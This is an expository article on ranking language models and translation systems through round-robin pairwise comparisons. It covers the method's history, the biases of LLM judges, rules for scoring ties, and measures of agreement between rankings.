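# Ranking text-generation systems by round-robin pairwise tournaments: points, ties and the cost of comparing every pair

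## Round-robin tournaments between text generators

In a round-robin tournament, every contestant meets every other equally often. When researchers evaluate text generators this way, the contestants are systems such as language models and translation engines. All the systems respond to the same fixed set of prompts or source texts. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads two systems' responses to one input and picks the better one or declares a tie. The organiser adds up the verdicts across all pairs and inputs and ranks the systems by their totals.

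Text generators are ranked by tournament because much of what they write has no single right answer. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test against a key, but two good wedding speeches may not have a sentence in common. An older method measures how closely each system's text matches a model answer written by a person, called the reference. BLEU, a long-standing measure in machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with the reference. A translation is limited by its source text, but an essay or a piece of advice is not, so a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference will share few of its words and score badly. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) call such measures often ill-suited to open-ended uses of language models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating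 Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that many tasks have several valid answers and no agreed gold standard.

Comparing two texts is easier for a judge than scoring them, because the judge only has to prefer one and doesn't need to know what an ideal text looks like or what separates a six from a seven on a ten-point scale. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) say they compare translations in pairs because relative preferences need less calibration than scores and allow finer distinctions. The drawback is that the resulting ranking is also relative, so the best of four poor systems still comes first. The ranking can also be no better than the judge, because the judge's preferences replace the missing answer key.

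### From one match to the table of all pairs

A match is one comparison of two systems' answers to one input. Suppose the input is a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. Systems A and B each write an answer. The organiser replaces the systems' names with neutral labels and gives both answers to the judge, along with the request. The judge picks the better answer or says that neither is better. The organiser then records a win for the system that wrote the better answer and a loss for the other, or a tie for both. If the judge is a language model, a single prompt can contain everything it needs. Wu and colleagues use a prompt that contains the source text, two translations and an instruction to pick the more accurate and more natural one, and it allows only three replies: A, B or tie.

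Four systems form six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. If each pair meets once on each of 20 inputs, the tournament has 6 × 20 = 120 matches, and each system plays 60 of them. With n systems and m inputs, there are m × n(n − 1)/2 matches. The following table gives invented results for such a tournament. Each cell shows the row system's wins (W), ties (T) and losses (L) against the column system.

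| | A | B | C | D | All 60 matches | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 9W 4T 7L | 12W 3T 5L | 14W 2T 4L | 35W 9T 16L | 65.8% |
| **B** | 7W 4T 9L | – | 10W 4T 6L | 11W 5T 4L | 28W 13T 19L | 57.5% |
| **C** | 5W 3T 12L | 6W 4T 10L | – | 8W 6T 6L | 19W 13T 28L | 42.5% |
| **D** | 4W 2T 14L | 4W 5T 11L | 6W 6T 8L | – | 14W 13T 33L | 34.2% |

The table lists every pair twice, once from each system's side, so the half below the diagonal repeats the half above it. The organiser calculates totals using a points rule, which sets the points for a loss, a tie and a win, in that order. The last column uses 0–½–1. System A gets 35 points from wins and 4½ from ties, and its total of 39½ points from 60 matches gives a win rate of 65.8%. Each match adds exactly one point to the combined total under this rule, so the organiser can check the bookkeeping by confirming that the four totals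 add up to 120 and the win rates average 50%.

The cells show how far apart the systems are, which the final order A, B, C, D does not. A finishes above B, but it won only nine of their 20 matches and lost seven, and two different verdicts would have made them level. A's lead over D is much larger.

Instead of comparing every pair, an evaluation can choose one system as an anchor and compare each of the other systems only with it, which would reduce the 120 matches above to 60. In an open arena, users bring their own prompts, so there is no shared set of inputs, and some pairs of systems meet far more often than others. In absolute scoring, the judge grades each answer on a scale without seeing a rival answer. This would take 80 gradings here, and its defenders say it need not give a worse ranking.

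### From medieval elections to language-model judges

The table of all pairs is some seven centuries old. The Catalan mystic and philosopher Ramon Llull wanted a fair way to elect abbots and bishops, and described one in a tract. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) edited the tract for the first time in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* and date it to between 1274 and 1283. It opens with a figure of 120 cells, one for each pair among 16 candidates. For each cell, the two candidates whose letters are in the cell leave the hall, and the remaining electors declare on oath which of the two is worthier. A clerk puts a dot by the letter of the one with more votes, or by both letters if the votes are equal. The candidate with the most dots after the last cell wins the office.

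A dot records who won a pair but not by how much. In the table above, Llull's rule would give A three dots, B two, C one and D none, and A's narrow win over B would count as much as its large win over D. The method was also slow: Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate five to ten minutes for each cell, or ten to twenty hours for an election. They suspect that Llull wanted something simpler when he wrote a later tract, in 1299, in which the loser of each comparison drops out and 16 candidates need only 15 rounds. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) recount in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* that medieval Europe never adopted these ideas and then forgot them. The modern version is named after Copeland, whose 1951 proposal differs from Llull's mainly in what it awards for a tie.

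Machine-translation researchers compared systems in pairs on a large scale well before there were chatbots to compare. The annual Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) ran contests in which human assessors saw a source sentence with up to five translations and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers then split each ranking into pairs. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, prints an example from the 2010 German–English contest, in which an assessor ranked one translation first, one second, two joint third and one fourth. This ranking gives ten pairwise results, nine wins and one tie.

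This is an efficient way to gather comparisons, though the ten results are not ten separate judgments. WMT did not run a true round-robin, because assessors could not cover every sentence for every pair, so the organisers drew samples. The German–English contest had 25 systems, plus a human translation included as a quality control, and produced 10,424 implied comparisons. That is about 32 for each of the 325 possible pairs, and different pairs were compared on different sentences. Researchers later disagreed about how to score such data, especially how much credit to give for a tie.

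A sister campaign, the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), did run every match. *The IWSLT 2011 Evaluation Campaign on Automatic Talk Translation*, by Federico, Stüker and colleagues, reports nine entries and 400 sentences for the contest in translating talks from English into French. Nine entries form 36 pairs, which makes 14,400 matches, and three crowd workers judged each match. The 43,200 judgments took just over 20 days and cost 750 dollars. The published table of all pairs has the same form as the invented one above, but in percentages. For example, an online translation service that the organisers had added beat the entry of the German research centre DFKI on 57% of the sentences, lost on 28.5% and tied on 14.5%. The workers agreed with one another only modestly, but most of the differences between systems were statistically significant because each pair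 was compared on so many sentences.

The following year's campaign had a smaller round-robin for Chinese–English dialogues. *Overview of the IWSLT 2012 Evaluation Campaign* (Federico, Cettolo and colleagues, 2012) reports four systems, 400 sentences, 2,400 matches and 7,200 judgments. It describes the round-robin as the most complete way to rank systems but a costly one. For talks, the campaign tried a double-elimination tournament instead.

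In April 2023 a group based mainly at Berkeley began to collect votes on Chatbot Arena, a free site where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the systems' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked for preferences instead of scores because they could hardly hold so many different voters to one grading standard. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 systems. The organisers paired systems of similar strength more often, because another vote on such a pair is most informative. This makes good use of visitors' time, but it departs from the round-robin format, as does the use of different prompts for different pairs.

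In the same year, researchers began to use language models in place of human judges. The early judge was usually GPT-4, which later models have since overtaken. AlpacaEval, an influential early benchmark, needed fewer comparisons because it compared every system with one anchor. Full round-robins followed once judgments became cheap enough. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran one in 2026 with 22 systems and 750 inputs. Comparing all 231 pairs on every input took 173,250 matches, twelve times as many as in the English–French contest of 2011. They repeated the tournament with five different judges.

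The format has since been used to compare single translations instead of systems. For the WMT contest of 2026, Wu and colleagues had two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, translate each text and then revise their own translations seven times. Each model's eight versions played a round-robin among themselves, and the version with the best balance of wins over losses went forward. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged both round-robins. Eight versions form 28 pairs, and the judge saw each pair in both orders, so each round-robin took 56 calls. To decide between the two winners, the judge then compared each of them with all eight of the other model's versions. The whole procedure took 142 calls per text, compared with 240 for a full round-robin among all 16 versions. They trace the procedure back to Llull. An odd verdict on one pair affects reliability more here than in a tournament between systems,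 because there are no other texts to average it out.

### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

WMT's organisers also used their human ranking to evaluate automatic measures such as BLEU, rating each measure by how closely its ranking of the systems matched the human one. In nearly all research on tournament design, one ranking likewise serves as the standard, often that of Chatbot Arena or of a full round-robin, and researchers measure how closely a cheaper method matches it. They usually use rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

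There are two common versions. Suppose that the tournament above puts the systems in the order A, B, C, D, and a panel of readers prefers B, A, C, D. Kendall's τ looks at the six pairs of systems. Five stand in the same order in both rankings and one, AB, is reversed, so

τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Spearman's ρ looks at how far each system has moved. A and B have each moved by one place, C and D not at all, and the squares of these distances, d², add up to 2. For n systems the formula, when no two share a rank, is

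ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

The agreement between the same two rankings is therefore 0.67 by τ and 0.80 by ρ. The two measures also differ on real data. In *LLMEval* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared a ranking from human star grades with one from human pairwise votes and obtained a ρ of 0.938 and a τ of 0.839. It is therefore a mistake to compare one paper's ρ with another's τ. The size of the gap also varies. If the panel had put A last, for an order of B, C, D, A, three pairs would agree and three would not, so τ would be 0. But ρ would be −0.2, because it squares the differences in rank and so gives extra weight to A's drop of three places.

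Of the two, τ is easier to interpret. When neither ranking has ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.90 means that the rankings agree on 95% of pairs. Neither measure accounts for margins, so if A and B change places, the loss is the same whether they were half a point or fifty points apart. τ is also coarse when there are few systems. Four systems can produce only seven different values, while with 22 systems, reversing a single pair changes τ by less than 0.01.

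Some authors multiply the coefficient by 100, so the τ of 22.4 that Wu and colleagues list for their chosen judge on English–Chinese texts means 0.224. This is much lower than the 0.839 above, but it measures agreement with human graders on how to rank eight translations of a single text. Rankings of whole systems combine verdicts from many inputs, which cancels out much of the noise in single verdicts.

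## Setting up the matches

The organiser must first choose the inputs, the judge, the verdicts the judge may give, and the order in which the judge reads the answers.

### Choosing the inputs

Every system answers the same inputs so that its results against different opponents are comparable. If system A were compared with B mostly on poems and with C mostly on algebra, part of the difference between the two results would come from the difference in subject.

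Organisers should also vary the inputs, because systems have different strengths. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 988 sets of unexplained facts from six fields, such as the logs of a failing server, and asked for hypotheses worth testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in financial analysis but fourth in machine learning. The judge's ranking matched that of human experts closely in financial analysis (τ = 0.97) but much less so in biomedical science (τ = 0.53), so organisers can't assume that a judge checked on one kind of input is reliable on another.

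An input that every system handles well produces only ties and arbitrary verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues tried 17 kinds of task in 2023, the best system led mainly in conversation, mathematics and reasoning. The gap between systems also varied by criterion. On a scale of one to three stars, the best and worst systems differed by 0.85 in informativeness and 0.78 in accuracy, but all did well on harmlessness. Tasks that separated the systems of 2023 may no longer separate current ones, and a small trial run with a few systems can show whether they do.

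### The verdict scale

The simplest scale has two grades, so the judge must pick the better answer. A third grade allows a tie. With five grades, the judge can also distinguish a clear win from a slight one. Zhong and colleagues convert their five grades into win shares, the part of one win that goes to each system. System A gets 1 for a clear win, 0.75 for a slight win, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for a slight loss and 0 for a clear loss. Its opponent gets the rest, so each match is worth one point in total.

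Using even steps assumes that four slight wins are worth as much as two clear wins and two ties, since both total three points. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, counts a clear win as three wins and a slight win as one, which favours a system that sometimes wins by a wide margin. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) scored the same experiment both ways and reached the same conclusions.

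### The judge and its instructions

Different judges can produce very different rankings from the same answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena matches between nine systems. A visitor had already voted on each match. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with the human ranking at a τ of 0.89. Two larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna only 0.17, though it ran with its reasoning turned off. The human votes record what visitors liked, which isn't always the more correct answer, so the larger models may have applied different standards. Still, finding out whether a judge suits the task takes a small set of matches with human verdicts, since neither its size nor its price shows this.

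The wording of the instructions also affects the verdicts. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a reworded prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. When Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's usual instructions with a shorter set that asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The organiser should therefore finalise the prompt before the tournament and publish it with the results.

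### Position bias

Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. An organiser can detect this by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times, while one that follows position picks, say, whichever answer comes second. The bias is much stronger in some judges than in others. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs, choosing the second summary both times on 68 and the first both times on 38.

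The direction of position bias can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, with the article either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first-placed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-placed summary in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. An organiser therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that judges always favour the first summary.

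Newer judges are more consistent, but the order of the two texts still affects their choices. In Han and Kim's study, the two orders gave the same result in 78.5% of matches for GPT-6 Luna and 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Wu and colleagues found that swapping the order of two translations changed the judge's preference in 10–18% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 30–54% for the older GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long texts seem to be harder to judge consistently. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgments on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

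### Judging each pair in both orders

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge every match twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of calls. Judging each match once, in a random order, avoids the extra calls. Each system then comes first about half the time, so the bias largely averages out of the totals, but it still distorts individual verdicts.

Xu and colleagues compared swapping the order of the answers with choosing it at random, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, both now outdated. They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer being better, averaged it over both orders, and counted how often the preferences among three systems formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Swapping produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than random order with GPT-4-Turbo, but slightly more with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

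Averaging over both orders can remove a judge's position bias, but it can't create a preference between the answers if the judge has none. Suppose a strong judge gives A's answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. The average is 82.5%, a clear win for A. A weak judge might give 95% and 7%, which average 51%, so a point or two of noise decides the match. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages clustered near 50%. When it compared three systems' answers to each input, reversing the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of inputs.

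### When the two verdicts disagree

The organiser also needs a rule for matches in which the order of the answers changes the verdict. Suppose A and B meet on 20 inputs and the judge uses five grades. On 12 inputs the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, calling A clearly better on eight and B clearly better on four. On the other eight, the judge calls A clearly better when A's answer comes first and B slightly better when B's comes first. Those two verdicts are worth 1 and 0.25 points to A, and there are three common ways to combine them.

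| Rule | A's points per disputed match | A's total | Matches counted | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the verdicts | 0.625 | 13 | 20 | 65.0% |
| Call a tie | 0.5 | 12 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Discard the match | – | 8 | 12 | 66.7% |

Zhong and colleagues average the verdicts from the two orders, which keeps the strength of both. When the verdicts disagree, Han and Kim call a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only when both orders agree, so a disagreement likewise gives neither side a win, though the rule sounds stricter. On a two-grade scale, averaging has the same effect as calling a tie, because a win and a loss average to one half.

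Discarding matches removes the inputs on which the systems are hardest to tell apart. Close pairs lose the most matches, so some pairs are compared less often than others. For a ranking by totals, averaging is the best default because it discards the least.

If one order gives a tie and the other a slight win, their average on the five-grade scale is 0.625. An organiser who converts averages back into wins, ties and losses will record this as a win on very weak evidence. Yorke found that counting such cases as ties made the outcomes a little more repeatable.

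A tie that comes from two conflicting verdicts doesn't mean the judge rated the answers equal. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts conflicted on about 24% to 45% of pairs. In about three quarters of these cases, the judge's confidence was above 95% in both orders of the answers.

Letting the judge declare a tie can increase disagreement between its verdicts in the two orders. In the experiments of Zarei and colleagues, an "Equal" option made complete reversals rarer in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement rose in six of the eight because judges often chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. Xu and colleagues also saw position bias grow when they allowed ties. Zarei and colleagues had more success when they asked for separate verdicts on four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency, and made the judge write an analysis before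 each verdict. Together with the "Equal" option, the written analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. However, the judge mostly answered "Equal" in both orders and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, so it needs many more inputs to separate two systems.

### Length bias

A judge may also prefer an answer because it is long. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which one answer was at least 300 characters longer than the other. GPT-4 chose the longer answer 78.8% of the time, and human judges chose it 51.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had the stronger length bias.

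Their own counts weaken that conclusion. The human judges declared a tie in 39.8% of these matches and GPT-4 in only 7.6%. Among matches with a winner, people chose the longer answer 14,679 times out of 17,202 and GPT-4 chose it 5,606 times out of 6,576, which is 85% in both cases. The gap between 78.8% and 51.4% therefore arises because GPT-4 declared fewer ties. The 85% rate does not measure bias by itself, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

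Researchers test for length bias by artificially lengthening an answer and checking whether the judge likes it more. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that obvious filler made an answer less likely to win, while apparent elaboration could make it more likely to win. The strongest judges were close to neutral, and correcting their verdicts for length changed little and occasionally made them slightly worse. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, preferred expanded answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Because judges differ in this way, a length correction that improves one judge's verdicts could make another's worse.

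One of the two main ways to deal with length is to control the answers themselves. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of the matches that weren't ties, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. They then set each summary a target of 10% of its article's length, had a program count the words, and sent summaries that missed the target back for revision. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. This method works well for summaries, where brevity is part of the task, but it would suit open questions poorly, because deciding how much to write is part of the skill being tested.

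The second way is to correct the verdicts afterwards. Xu and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how much of each preference comes from the difference in length, then predicts the preference for answers of equal length. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between their round-robin ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.854 to 0.964. Some of this large gain comes from applying similar corrections to both sides, because the Arena ranking they used had also been corrected for style, including length.

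### Verdicts that change on a rerun

A judge may reverse its verdict when given the same prompt again, partly because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. The minority share exceeded 20% on 28% of questions, but the verdict never changed on roughly three in ten. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. At the normal setting, 11 verdicts were needed for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

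These rates are probably high for a typical tournament. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between repeats, so position bias caused some of the flips. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) kept the order fixed and found flip rates of 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 over ten reruns.

Yorke measured how such changes affect the total score. In three runs at temperature zero, GPT-4.1 compared two systems on the same 500 prompts, in both orders. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss. This figure counts differences between two runs, so it isn't comparable with Yagubyan's 13.6%. If 14% of a judge's verdicts on a question go against the majority, two random verdicts will differ about 24% of the time. The total score still stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100. Between the first two runs,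 56 prompts moved towards one system and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

The order of systems with close scores is less stable than the total. When Yorke placed the three runs in a table with 27 other systems, the same system ranked 11th, 7th and 11th.

### Requiring several judges to agree

Another response to unreliable verdicts is to use several judges and award a win only when enough of them agree. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, tested how much agreement to require. Language models wrote profiles of researchers' expertise from the abstracts of their papers, and 20 researchers ranked the profiles of their own work. Five small, older language models then judged the same profiles in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A match was a draw unless one profile received the required share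 of the verdicts.

| Agreement needed for a win | Spearman's ρ with the researchers' rankings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 75% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| No threshold, every verdict counts separately | 0.82 |

The strict thresholds produced too many draws. If five judges each independently pick the better text 80% of the time, all five will pick it in only 33% of matches (0.8⁵), but at least three will in 94%. Requiring unanimity therefore turns most of the correct majority verdicts into draws to avoid a few wrong ones. The experiment was small and its correlations varied widely between researchers, so it can't establish the exact differences between thresholds.

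The arithmetic also overstates the benefit of a majority vote, because real judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of the matches where each named a winner. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Some of those human votes were probably careless, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong each time. But a panel is more useful for guarding against an unlucky choice of judge than for improving on a good one, since a majority of all five judges reached a τ of 0.78 with the human ranking, below the 0.89 of the best single judges.

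### Judges that also compete

A language model that judges a tournament may favour its own answers. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting an independent estimate of quality from the score a judge gives its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it. It suggests testing whether the judge favours its own wrong answers more than those of an equally capable model.

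Judges don't always favour their own output. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena-Hard with other judges' ratings and found differences ranging from −38% to +90%. Zarei and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries.

The bias can extend to other models from the same company. None of Han and Kim's five judges was among the nine systems, but older models from the same companies were. Compared with human voters, Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's systems 0.10 more points per match, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave Google's 0.16 more, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Anthropic's systems 0.10 fewer. Such differences are large enough to change a ranking. Human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both put it fourth.

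In a round-robin of n systems, a judge that also competes takes part in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n. That is half of all matches with four systems and 9% with 22. The best solution is a judge from a company with no system in the contest, but a tournament of leading models may leave no good candidate. Leaving out matches that involve the judge's own company would have removed 31% to 63% of Han and Kim's data. The organiser can instead run the tournament with judges from two companies and check whether each company's systems place higher under its own judge. Bias towards the judge's own company largely stops being a problem when all the competitors use the same underlying model, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, where GPT-5.1 judged different search pipelines that all used GPT-5.1 to write their answers.

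## Points for a win, a tie and a loss

A points rule turns the counts of wins, ties and losses for every pair of systems into a ranking. The common rules all give more points for a win than for a loss, but they differ in what they give for a tie. This choice has little effect when ties are rare or when every system ties about equally often. But ties can be frequent even when the judge hardly ever declares one. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the language model Phi-4 compared pairs of continuations of web text in both orders, and a system won only if Phi-4 preferred it both times. Phi-4 answered "about equally good" in 0.3% of its calls, yet 22.8% of matches ended in a tie because the two orders gave different results.

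### The rules in use

Rankings of language models usually give 1 point for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Arena-style leaderboards record results this way, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains. Zhang and colleagues used the same values in 2023 and called them football's points system, although football had by then given three points for a win for decades.

Some organisers use −1–0–1, so that a system's total is its wins minus its losses. This gives the same ranking as 0–½–1 whenever every system plays the same number of matches, N, because

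wins − losses = 2 × (wins + ½ × ties) − N.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) has a language model compare texts in pairs, and gives each text 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the model always picks the better text and each pair meets once, four texts must score 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the totals for longer lists are also spaced two points apart. The researchers estimate the model's error rate from the distance between the actual totals and these expected ones. This works only if no two texts are equally good, because a deserved tie would look like a mistake.

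Football gives 0 points for a loss, 1 for a tie and 3 for a win, so a tie is worth a third of a win. Three other rules come from the WMT translation contests, where organisers and critics argued over them for several years. The first counts wins as a share of all matches, so a tie is worth the same as a loss. The second counts wins plus ties, so a tie is worth as much as a win. The third divides wins by wins plus losses, which leaves ties out.

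Copeland's rule, the modern form of Llull's, gives a system one point for each opponent it beat on more inputs than it lost to, and half a point for each opponent it tied with overall. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) defines it this way, with voters in place of inputs. Other papers, such as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), use the name for the number of matches won, so it helps to check which rule a paper means.

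0–½–1 scoring and Copeland's rule are equivalent when each pair meets only once. For example, *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) compares several answers to one question in a round-robin. An answer gets one point if the judge picks it in both presentation orders, and each answer gets half a point if the judge's choice changes with the order. The two rules can give different rankings when each pair meets on many inputs.

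### The same results under each rule

Suppose four systems meet on 20 inputs per pair, with these invented results:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Ties | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| A–C | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| A–D | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| B–C | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| B–D | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| C–D | 9 | 4 | 7 |

Each system plays 60 matches. The rules give the following totals:

| | A | B | C | D |
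|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties, losses | 31, 8, 21 | 20, 32, 8 | 18, 17, 25 | 15, 15, 30 |
| 0–½–1 | 35 | **36** | 26½ | 22½ |
| −1–0–1 | 10 | **12** | −7 | −15 |
| 0–1–3 | **101** | 92 | 71 | 60 |
| Wins only | **31** (51.7%) | 20 (33.3%) | 18 (30.0%) | 15 (25.0%) |
| Wins plus ties | 39 (65.0%) | **52** (86.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 30 (50.0%) |
| Wins ÷ (wins + losses) | 59.6% | **71.4%** | 41.9% | 33.3% |
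| Copeland's rule | **2½** | **2½** | 1 | 0 |

C finishes ahead of D under every rule, since it has more wins, more ties and fewer losses. A and B change places because A usually wins or loses, while B ties more than half its matches. A has 11 more wins than B, and B has 24 more ties than A, so B leads whenever a tie is worth more than 11/24 (about 0.46) of a win. B therefore leads narrowly when a tie is worth half a win, and A leads when it is worth a third.

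A and B each won six of the matches between them, so the difference comes from their matches against C and D. A won 25 of these and lost 15, while B won 14, lost only two and tied 24. Someone who cares mainly about outright wins would choose A, and someone who wants to avoid being beaten would choose B.

Copeland's rule puts A and B level because each beat both C and D and, as with Llull's dots, the margins don't count. With four systems, a total can take only seven values, from 0 to 3 in steps of a half, so shared places are common. A single verdict can also change the ranking. If the judge had preferred A in one of its eight ties with B, A would lead by 3 points to 2 under Copeland's rule, while 0–½–1 would put them level on 35½.

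Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation leagues*, found the same problems in simulated robot football. They had eight teams play about 1,000 games for each of the 28 pairs and ranked the teams in two ways. The first method added up a team's average points per game against each opponent, with three points for a win. The second awarded points once per pair, after rounding the average score to whole goals. In one pairing from the 2012 field, the Gliders team averaged 0.56 goals to its opponent's 0.46. This rounded to a 1–0 win and earned three points, as many as WrightEagle got for averaging 12.1 goals to 0.1 in another pairing. WrightEagle led the runner-up by 18.9 points to 18.2 under the first method, but under the second both had 19 points and only goal difference separated them. In the 2013 field, the teams in third and fourth place swapped positions between the two methods.

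Copeland's rule is safer when the systems differ widely in performance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest between language-model agents that had to cooperate and bargain. In one comparison of ranking methods, Copeland's rule, Elo ratings and two other voting rules all ranked the top three agents in the same order.

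### Why a tie should count as half a win

Besides custom, there is a statistical case for scoring a loss 0, a tie ½ and a win 1. Suppose each system has an underlying strength, and the chances of a win, a tie and a loss depend on the difference between two systems' strengths. An organiser could estimate the strengths from the full record of who beat whom. A points total discards most of that record, but Szczecinski (2026), in *Ranking by points and ordinal models*, worked out when the total keeps all the information about strength. Statisticians call such a total sufficient. Two tournaments with the same schedule and the same totals then lead to the same estimates, even if the individual results differ.

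Szczecinski proves that points totals are sufficient only if every match awards the same total number of points and the outcomes follow one particular family of statistical models. The proof starts with different sets of results that give the same total. Under 0–1–3 scoring, A gets three points against B from three ties or from one win and two losses. If A's total contains all the information about A's strength, these two sets of results must support the same conclusions about A's strength.

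For B, however, the three ties are worth three points, while two wins and a loss are worth six. If B's total holds all the information about B's strength, the two sets of results must be different evidence about B. But matches between A and B only provide evidence about the difference between their strengths, so the two sets can't be equivalent for one system and different for the other. To avoid this contradiction, every match must distribute the same number of points, so that two sets of results that give A the same total also give B the same total. Under 0–1–3, a match with a winner distributes three points and a tie only two.

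If every match must distribute the same total number of points, a tie is worth half a win. When a match has a winner, the winner gets w points and the loser gets 0, for a total of w. In a tie, each system gets t points, for a total of 2t. The totals must be equal, so t = w/2.

The remaining step concerns opponents. A total doesn't show where the points came from, so an extra win over the strongest system must affect the estimate exactly as much as an extra win over the weakest. This seems odd, since beating the strongest system is more impressive. But if two systems have the same total and one of them has an extra win over the strongest, it must have done worse against somebody weaker. For the totals to be sufficient, the surprising win and the surprising loss have to cancel out exactly. They do so only if the probability of each outcome is proportional to

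exp(a + p × z),

where z is the system's strength minus its opponent's, p is the number of points for the outcome (0, ½ or 1), and a is a constant that reflects how common the outcome is. When z increases, the odds of a tie over a loss and the odds of a win over a tie both grow by the same factor.

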